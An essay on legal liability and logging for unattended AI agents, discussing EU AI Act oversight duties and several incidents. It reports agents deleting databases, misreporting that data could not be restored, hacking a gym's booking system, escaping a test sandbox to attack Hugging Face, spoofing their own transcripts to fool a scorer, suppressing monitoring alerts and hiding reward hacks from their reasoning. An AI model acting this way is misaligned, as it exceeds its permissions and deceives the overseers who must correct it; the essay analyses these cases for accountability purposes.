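Suppose a recruitment agency uses an agent to rank job applicants overnight. Employment is on the list of high-risk uses, and under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a human is involved. The guidelines also cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the article's wording but defeat its purpose. This is plausible given how people respond to a stream of prompts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight arranged in advance can be compatible with the article, but this does not settle who should be responsible for arranging it.

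Others are more doubtful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the article assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the article as requiring a system to work out case by case how much oversight is needed, and concludes that no existing runtime infrastructure does this.

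Whether the agency has effective oversight probably depends on what its agent does before morning. If the agent only ranks applicants, a trained recruiter can read the ranking at nine o'clock and disregard it. If it also sends rejection letters at three in the morning, a stop button hardly amounts to effective oversight while the system is in use, because nobody is awake to press it. The agency would have a better case if the agent alerted a trained person on call or held the letters until morning.

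The Act does require specific human approval in one case. A remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, can search all night, but its operator may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

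The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks weaker than the others. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that knowing about the bias does not prevent it, a provider could comply by adding a paragraph to the manual without making overseers any less prone to it.

### When reading the output creates liability

Reviewing an agent's work can also expose the reviewer to a claim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggested that, under English defamation law, a person counts as a publisher if they took part in or authorised the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thought a person was more likely to count as a publisher if they manually review the AI's output before it appears.

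The taskforce thought the same of anyone who deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. So a company whose agent posts product comparisons every night would gain little by not reading them, and would lose the chance to remove a false statement about a competitor.

The incentive is more troubling for private individuals. If English law applied to MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, neither of the taskforce's two factors would clearly fit the operator, who called the project a social experiment and denied reading the post before it was published. An operator who had read the post and allowed it to be published would fit the first factor. The taskforce stressed that each case depends on its facts, so a court could still find that an operator who gave an agent a blog and let it run unsupervised had authorised what it wrote.

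The rule does not apply to the photo shop, because deleting an album does not publish anything. In a negligence claim, a careful review would normally help the shop.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how rare violations are. A vendor with a thousand photo shops could do this with real users. The shops' agents make about 10,000 large deletion requests a year, and the vendor could plant one wrong request for every 200, or 50 in all. Employees would receive half as ordinary prompts. The other half would be held until morning and shown with previews of the albums and the date each customer last opened one. Every deletion would go to a holding area first, so customers wouldn't lose photographs if an employee missed an error.

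With 25 planted requests in each group, catch rates of 14 and 50 per cent would mean 3 or 4 refusals against 12 or 13, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The vendor would also have to count the harmless requests that employees refused, because an employee who refused everything would catch every error. The shops would have to agree to take part, and knowing about the tests might make their staff more alert. Airports want that effect when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

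If the morning reviewers caught most of the planted errors, the operator view would be stronger, because a shop that ran its agent without such a review would have given up a real safeguard. If they caught one in seven, even with the previews and the extra time, human approval would add little knowledge. Protection would then depend more on limits and recoverable deletions, which the makers are often better placed to build.

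Testing Elish's concern would take a separate experiment. Researchers could give mock jurors the same story of lost albums and change only the employee's part. Some would read about a clerk who approved a list of file names in seconds, and others about a clerk who had half an hour and could open every album. If the jurors blamed both clerks equally, the first would be in a moral crumple zone.

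## Who could have foreseen and prevented the harm in five incidents

Experiments with planted errors measure how well a reviewer might do, but real incidents are better evidence of who could have prevented a particular harm, because they show who controlled the agent's access and what each party already knew. In five incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted two companies' databases, interrupted a service at Amazon, removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and broke into Hugging Face. Only the Hugging Face agents clearly ran with nobody watching. The other incidents still matter for unattended runs, because a limit that fails while the user is present will also fail when the user is away.

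### What happened

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosted his database. He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to a news report quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. During a code freeze, when nothing should have changed, the agent deleted a database of executives' contact details. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent to always show him proposed changes first, but the software did not enforce this instruction. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it himself, but the news report quoted in the blog post credits Replit.

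That December, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's own agent, Kiro, work on a problem. Kiro deleted a system in order to recreate it, causing a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It attributed the problem to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The newspaper also reported a second outage, but Amazon called the claim that this second outage had affected AWS "entirely false", according to The Stack.

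PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. The error began in staging, a test copy of the system, and should not have affected the live system. The deletion took nine seconds, so even somebody watching would hardly have had time to stop it.

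Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne and works in the AI industry, asked an agent to get him into an often overbooked pilates class, and it hacked the gym's booking system, according to *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026). The agent removed the customer at the head of the waiting list, which moved Bird from fourth to third, and could not put the customer back when Bird asked, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Bird was present and, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), had asked the agent to move him up the list, but he had not approved removing anyone. The agent used OpenClaw, the same open-source software as MJ Rathbun, with a model from Anthropic. The story rests largely on Bird's account.

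In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both developer and operator. It had trained the models and was testing their hacking skills in July 2026 when agents got out of an environment that should have been isolated. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents had apparently been trying to get the answers to a test and that five customer datasets were accessed. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for a week, according to sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

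| Incident | Who set the access | Was a person present? | Missing safeguard | Who accepted responsibility | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit, as vendor and host | Yes, the user | Separate test and live databases | Replit's chief executive, in public | Lemkin lost time; Replit offered a refund |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Amazon, as operator and vendor | Engineers, who reportedly let the agent work alone | Narrower access, second reviewer | Amazon, for a user's error but not for its AI | Mainly Amazon |
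| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS and its host, Railway | Unclear | Confirmation step, backups kept elsewhere | Nobody fully; Crane mostly faulted suppliers | PocketOS and its clients |
| Gym, reported August 2026 | The user, and a flaw in the booking system | Yes, the user | Checks in the booking system | Nobody | The customer who lost a place |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, as developer and operator | Apparently not | Reliable isolation, quick detection | OpenAI promised changes but disputes the lawsuit's framing | Hugging Face and its users |

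### Who could have set a limit

A limit set in advance could have prevented most of this harm, even if nobody spotted the mistake in time. Within days of the deletion, Replit announced that it was automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. The quick response suggests that these precautions had been feasible earlier. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of carelessness, because companies might then avoid making them. A claimant can still use them to show that a precaution was possible if the company denies it.

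Lemkin could have kept his own copy of the data, but only Replit could change how its product separated databases. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame the customer and wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". That comes close to accepting a duty to prevent such harm, although refunding a subscription is much less than a promise to pay for whatever the agent destroys.

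Amazon's explanation instead places responsibility on the user, who worked for Amazon. According to The Decoder, the company told reporters it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools than without them. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same access could have caused the same outage. But the access only explains why the deletion was possible. Amazon also built the agent that chose to delete the system, and reportedly did not require a second person to review such changes until after the incident. If all of that counts as user error, the engineer could end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The distinction matters less to customers, because Amazon was responsible for both the access and the agent.

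The PocketOS case is harder because four companies were involved. Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor's maker supplied the agent, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS used the agent. Crane gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway allowed a single command to erase a database and its backups without confirmation, and its access keys were not limited to the test system. It had also been promoting coding agents to its customers, so it could have foreseen that one would send a delete command.

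A delay before permanent deletion, like the holding area at the photo shop, would have protected every Railway customer. PocketOS could also have protected itself by keeping a copy of its data with another company. Both precautions were cheap, and each company could have acted without the other. Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). By then, PocketOS had started rebuilding its records by hand, and its clients had lost the use of a system they needed to run their businesses.

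In the gym case, some commentators blamed the booking software. Graham Barlow of TechRadar thought it should never have been so easy to break, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. He now tells his own agents to use only the options available to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Those instructions are sensible when someone is at the keyboard, but they are a weak safeguard overnight, when there is nobody to ask. Lemkin's agent had ignored a similar instruction even while he was there.

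Bird said afterwards that he didn't beat himself up about it, but that it was a warning to use the agent responsibly. According to the news aggregator AInauten News, law professor Jeannie Paterson argued that someone who deploys an agent can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if they didn't intend it. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had replied to requests for comment when Engadget published its report.

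### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a kind of act

A careful person might well have predicted that an agent told to get a place in a full class would find an improper way to do it, even though nobody could have predicted that it would remove the first name on a particular waiting list. Paterson's argument works only if it is enough to foresee improper behavior in general, without foreseeing the specific act.

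British courts have faced the same difficulty with ordinary accidents. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workmen left a manhole open and unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while a boy was playing there, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In Doughty v Turner (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it treated the chemical eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which was foreseeable.

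The loss of the albums is more like Hughes than Doughty, because deleting the wrong files is the obvious danger of a deletion agent, whatever causes the mistake. The Hugging Face incident is harder to decide. OpenAI could argue that it foresaw agents failing or cheating on a test, and that hundreds of them attacking another company was a different kind of event. But OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, which it had little reason to do unless somebody thought they might reach something outside.

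The attempt at isolation also shows that OpenAI took some care, and it may not have known about the weakness that let the agents out. But it did not need to know about the weakness to watch for unusual traffic. If the accounts of a week's delay are correct, the attack had ended days before OpenAI noticed it. An alarm that alerted someone within an hour could have cut the attack short, no matter how the agents got out.

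#### What people knew at the time

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends as much on when it happened as on how it is described. When Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit could perhaps have argued that few people had seen such a failure. By April 2026, anyone who gave an agent access to a live database could have read about the incidents at Replit and Amazon. The law firm Mallesons now lists destroyed data among the known risks of agents and notes that "more than a few developers" have lost code this way.

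A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". This is useful evidence from inside the company, but it comes from one anonymous person speaking after the event. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Warnings, complaints and test results from before an incident are better evidence because the people who wrote them didn't know the outcome.

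The same caution applies to Alston & Bird (2026). Nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, the law firm wrote that the issue was "not if" an agent would hack autonomously "but when". This is a fair warning to companies that run agents now, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in early July. Australia's cyber security agency has a stronger claim to foresight, because its guidance had already warned that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve a goal. ASD (2026) pointed to that guidance in response to the gym incident. Most gym customers have never read such guidance, but someone who works in the AI industry had more reason to know of the risk.

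In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the common view among scholars that AI's unpredictability makes existing liability rules inadequate. He writes that AI decisions are imperfect, as human decisions are. Employers check the till even though they cannot predict which cashier will miscount the change or when.

#### A thousand customers

A company's size also affects what it can foresee. Suppose each photo shop that approves every deletion has a 1 per cent chance of disaster in a year, and one shop's bad luck does not affect another's. The chance that a vendor with *n* such customers sees at least one disaster in a year is:

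1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 10 per cent for a vendor with ten customers, 63 per cent with a hundred and 99.996 per cent with a thousand. The vendor with a thousand customers can expect ten disasters a year, or about one every five weeks, and can budget for the losses.

The formula does not work for a fault that affects every shop at once. If a bad update had a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying all thousand archives, the average loss would still be ten archives a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the vendor would see no losses. The vendor would get no warning from experience, so it would have to look for the danger by testing updates and releasing them to a few shops first.

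Even a vendor that expects ten disasters is not necessarily careless, because there may be no precaution worth its cost. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability in these cases if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The question is less of a problem at the photo shop, where the holding area costs far less than the losses it would prevent.

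### California's case against OpenAI

A court may soon have to decide how much OpenAI should have foreseen. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He had announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month.

The suit has two legal grounds. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He also alleges a public nuisance, which means interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. He argues that the company's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging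 Face hack*).

Bonta wants binding orders to end the practices, the return of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. The two defendants would owe a combined $400,000 if it counted one for each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. Penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its costs.

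#### What the state says OpenAI should have known

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He means that this kind of attack was foreseeable, and the state does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI expected one on Hugging Face in particular. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

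The gap between 80 and 27 supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public, if it had a reason to disclose the rest or gave the impression that there were no others. It supports foreseeability only if enough of the incidents happened before the July attack and OpenAI knew about them by then. The state's other evidence includes OpenAI's reports in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and in November that more capable models are harder to supervise. These reports came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July, but they could help Bonta argue that the danger continues and that the court should order changes.

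An earlier incident may be more important. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered an Australian government portal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The company disclosed it three months later. If staff knew about it in June, they had a recent warning that an agent with a harmless task might break into someone else's system. If they found out only while investigating the July attack, the incident is weaker evidence that they could have foreseen the attack, though it raises the question of why nobody had noticed.

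The public nuisance claim may also depend on actual knowledge. In People v ConAgra (2017), a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could argue that its case is different because it was running a test that went wrong, not promoting a dangerous use. eNCA said in a photo caption that developers had not anticipated the agents' escape. That may be true, but Bonta's claim could still stand if OpenAI had already lost control of other agents.

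#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, and to stronger safeguards, which the company has said include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

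The point about other labs could hurt OpenAI as well as help it. If every lab struggles to contain its agents, a court may accept that nobody had a reliable method. But it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable once the whole industry has identified it. Following common practice is not always a defence either. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboats unfit for their voyage because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few other tugs had them.

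If California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy covers a suit brought by the state, it may prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI could still offer evidence that the attack was unforeseeable. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. A coalition of state attorneys general has separately demanded information from OpenAI and also alleges inadequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

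### How much the choice of model matters

Makers and operators can also reduce risk by choosing a different model. Suppose a safety test found that agents built on one model cheated in 1 per cent of runs, and those built on another in 50 per cent. Other things being equal, the first model would be the safer choice for unattended work.

The Hugging Face and gym incidents were close to cheating. At Hugging Face, the agents seem to have been trying to get test answers, and at the gym, the agent bypassed the queue. The photo shop incident has less to do with cheating, because its agent lists the wrong albums by mistake and gains nothing from it, and even a model that never cheats could misread dates.

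Rates like these would not measure how much damage a cheating agent would do, or how often real work gives an agent a reason to cheat. If the photo shop used the safer model every night, it could not estimate its yearly cheating incidents by multiplying 365 runs by 1 per cent, which gives about four, because tidying albums may never offer a shortcut worth taking. The rates also would not show what an operator's permission settings would have stopped.

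The results could still affect responsibility. A vendor that knew them and chose the model with the 50 per cent rate for unattended work should be able to explain that choice and show what limits it added. Results that came out only after an incident would not be evidence of what the vendor should have known beforehand.

### What would settle who should have acted

In the OpenAI case, the most useful facts are when each of the 80 incidents happened and who in the company knew about it before July. The court will also have to decide how to describe what OpenAI needed to foresee. "Agents attack Hugging Face" is probably too narrow for the state to prove, while "an agent does something unauthorised" is so broad that every developer would fail the test. "Agents leave a test environment and enter other people's systems" seems about right, because it is specific enough to suggest precautions such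 as better isolation and alarms on outside traffic.

In the PocketOS incident, it matters whether Railway had clearly told customers that backups shared storage with live data and that its access keys worked outside the test system. If it had, PocketOS had good reason to keep another copy. If not, only Railway knew how much one command could destroy. Cursor's responsibility depends on whether it asked for approval before sending the command, and whether PocketOS had turned such prompts off.

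Amazon could settle much of its dispute with the Financial Times by publishing who granted the engineer's role, whether company rules allowed an agent to use it, and what the agent proposed before it acted. Replit's records of any earlier complaints about agents changing live data would show whether the company knew about the danger before Lemkin lost his data. In the gym case, the main questions are whether the booking software's developer knew about the flaw and what Bird told his agent it could do.

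Most of these facts are available only if somebody recorded them. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* points out that without a record of what an agent was allowed to do, what instructions it received and what it did, a company may be unable to tell an unavoidable failure from negligence.

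## What logs can prove

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between a person who acts and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The person must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The person may face consequences.

A log can help explain what happened, but even a complete one doesn't make a company accountable to anyone. If the photo shop published a perfect record of the night the albums disappeared, its customers would know which command destroyed the albums. They would still need someone who has to answer when they ask why there was no backup, and a body that can order compensation.

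### What an unattended run should record

If a log is going to identify a responsible person as well as a faulty command, it has to cover what people decided before the run. For an unattended run, it needs at least:

- the task, in the operator's own words;
- the permission settings that the software applied, and who last changed them;
- the versions of the model and the agent software;
- the credentials the agent used, meaning the keys or passwords that gave it access;
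- each action, with its time and result;
- each request that the software refused, and the rule that refused it.

The software may apply different settings from those the operator wrote. The Stanford project warned that a faulty settings file has no effect in headless mode, so a saved copy could show a deny list that the software never applied.

Refused requests can be the first sign of trouble, but they are easy to leave out of a log because nothing happened. During the July attack, Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, according to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents still reached one secret file, which contained 136 keys.

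Suppose the photo shop has a rule against large deletions, and its log for two nights in November looks like this:

| No. | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Nov, 10:12 | Account "owner" adds a rule: refuse deletions affecting more than 40 customers |
| 2 | 9 Nov, 03:00 | Run starts. Task: delete duplicates and abandoned uploads. Agent 4.1, model M7, key "nightly-cleanup". Rules in force: 1 |
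| 3 | 9 Nov, 03:04 | Request to delete the albums of 4,000 customers. Refused under the rule in record 1 |
| 4 | 9 Nov, 14:30 | Automatic update installs agent 4.2 |
| 5 | 10 Nov, 03:00 | Run starts. Same task, model and key. Agent 4.2. Rules in force: 0 |
| 6 | 10 Nov, 03:04 | Request to delete the albums of 4,000 customers. Allowed. Deletion complete |

Record 5 is strong evidence against the vendor, because nobody at the shop changed the rule and it stopped working after the update. Record 3 weakens the shop's position, because an employee who read the log at nine that morning would have had 18 hours to find out why the agent had sent a request to delete everything. The two requests also show that the update did not cause the agent's mistake, since the agent had made the same mistake the night before.

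The log does not show why the agent chose those albums, whether the vendor tested version 4.2, or whether reading the log was anyone's job. The customers would have to learn these things from the vendor's test results and the people involved.

### Hash chaining

The shop controls this log, and after the loss its owner might want to remove record 3. Hash chaining can expose such a change. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same one. In a chained log, the software calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

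hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. If the owner removes or rewrites record 3, h₃ changes, which changes h₄, h₅ and h₆. Anyone with the original h₆ can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

The owner could recalculate the later hashes too, so the method works only if somebody else holds a copy of h₆. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), and later founded a company that printed a hash every week in the *New York Times* classifieds. The photo shop could instead send its latest hash to the vendor after each run. The hash would reveal nothing about the albums to the vendor, and the shop could no longer alter that night's records without risking discovery. If the shop sent a hash only once a month, it would have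 up to a month to rewrite records.

Hash chaining cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, because the formula uses only the records. If the software had never written record 6, the next record would have become number 6, and every hash would still be correct. A false record also gets a correct hash. To find a missing or false record, an investigator needs a second source that does not depend on the agent's software. The storage company's log would show 4,000 customers' files disappearing at 03:04, whatever the agent's log contained.

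### How METR reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best evidence that records can work on a large scale. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's reasoning and actions. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board improvised by creating folders in a store of software packages.

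The researchers could trace the main steps to individual agents. One opened the message board on 8 July. On 10 July an agent known as 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and early the next day it discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. That afternoon another agent got its own code running on the company's servers. METR also concluded from the transcripts that OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to know how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first reported that they wanted the answers to the test.

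To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

A more serious problem was that some records were false. The agents believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they found a way to replace part of the software that ran their commands. The transcript then showed one command while another ran. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

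All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents edited some logs within their reach. He and his colleagues never saw them alter the original transcripts. Hash chaining would have protected those originals from later editing, but it would also have preserved "SPOOFTEST". The remedy is to record each command as it runs, using software that the agent cannot change, preferably on another machine.

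OpenAI supplied the data, chose the dates and could remove non-public information. METR reports that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

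The main limit on deciding who was responsible was that none of the seven questions OpenAI had agreed to covered how well its safeguards worked. The investigation therefore established in detail which agent did what, but very little about which people at OpenAI should have stopped it. California's lawyers will need internal messages and security reviews to establish that. In Bovens's terms, METR could question OpenAI on agreed subjects but could not impose consequences. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

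### Evidence that nobody had read

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months before the review found it. The two victims that the company had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

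The July search still missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a break-in from January in a group of transcripts it had not checked. It then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for a Claude model to review, and the company found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that relies on AI to read the records can also miss cases.

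An unread log can hurt the company that keeps it, because the company will find it hard to claim it didn't know what was in its own files. Anthropic accepted that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The photo shop would also find it hard to claim it didn't know about record 3.

The models could reach the internet because of what the company called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The transcripts of the models' commands cannot show which of the two firms should have checked the connection. Only the settings and a record of who approved them could show that.

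#### Shared and stolen credentials

The storage company's log identifies only the key that was used, and several people or programs may share a key. If the photo shop's owner, an employee's backup program and the agent all used the key "nightly-cleanup", the log wouldn't show which of them had acted. Stolen credentials are worse, because they can make an innocent account holder look responsible. One of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description.

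The agents' message board did not verify senders' names, and one agent accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so others could verify their messages, but only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages carried a signature. An operator can do better with almost no effort by giving each agent its own key and limiting the key's permissions to what the agent's job requires.

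### The agent's own account

Asking the agent is the easiest way to get an explanation after a loss, but the model writes that explanation as new text, based on the conversation so far. The explanation may be right, but it does not record how the model made its choice. Jer Crane described the reply of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database as a written confession. After another loss, Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his data, which was false.

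The reasoning that many models write before they act is better evidence, because it dates from the time of the action. Anthropic relied on such reasoning in July, when it reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. That account suited the company, which described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

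In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original run and given it clearer signs that its environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also tested automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

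#### Reasoning that leaves things out

Written reasoning is also becoming less complete. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

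The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when the testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. But if a model can solve a hard problem without written steps, its transcript may leave out the step that would explain a deletion.

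Records of actions are not always easy to interpret either. 凤凰网 reports another test, in which a monitor had access only to the models' actions as they tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs. In the attempts it carried out, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. An investigator has more time than a live monitor and can review the same actions knowing the outcome.

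Training can widen the difference between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Reward hacks are tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly. By the end, an investigator who searched the reasoning for admissions would have missed more than a third of them.

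Over the same period, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while mentions of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. A court should therefore use written reasoning to decide where to look, and rely on the record of actions to establish what happened.

### Legal duties to keep logs

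Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during its use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a vendor could argue that a log complies even if it does not show who changed the permission settings.

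Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of the operator. Each must keep only the logs it controls, so an operator whose agent runs on the vendor's servers may have none to keep.

Like the rules on human oversight, these duties begin in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They will not cover the photo shop.

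The shop's figures still show that six months can be too short. Its customers open an album about once a year on average. If the agent wrongly deleted a single customer's album, and customers opened theirs at random times, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that this customer would not notice within six months, and by then the log might be gone. Six months is long enough for a mass deletion, because some customer would probably notice within a day.

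### Legal duties to disclose them

Customers can use a log in the vendor's files only if they can see it, and Article 9 of the EU directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, gives them a way to get it. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take trade secrets into account. According to the directive's preamble, the manufacturer may also have to compile or sort its evidence into a new document, which would help customers facing a million lines of log.

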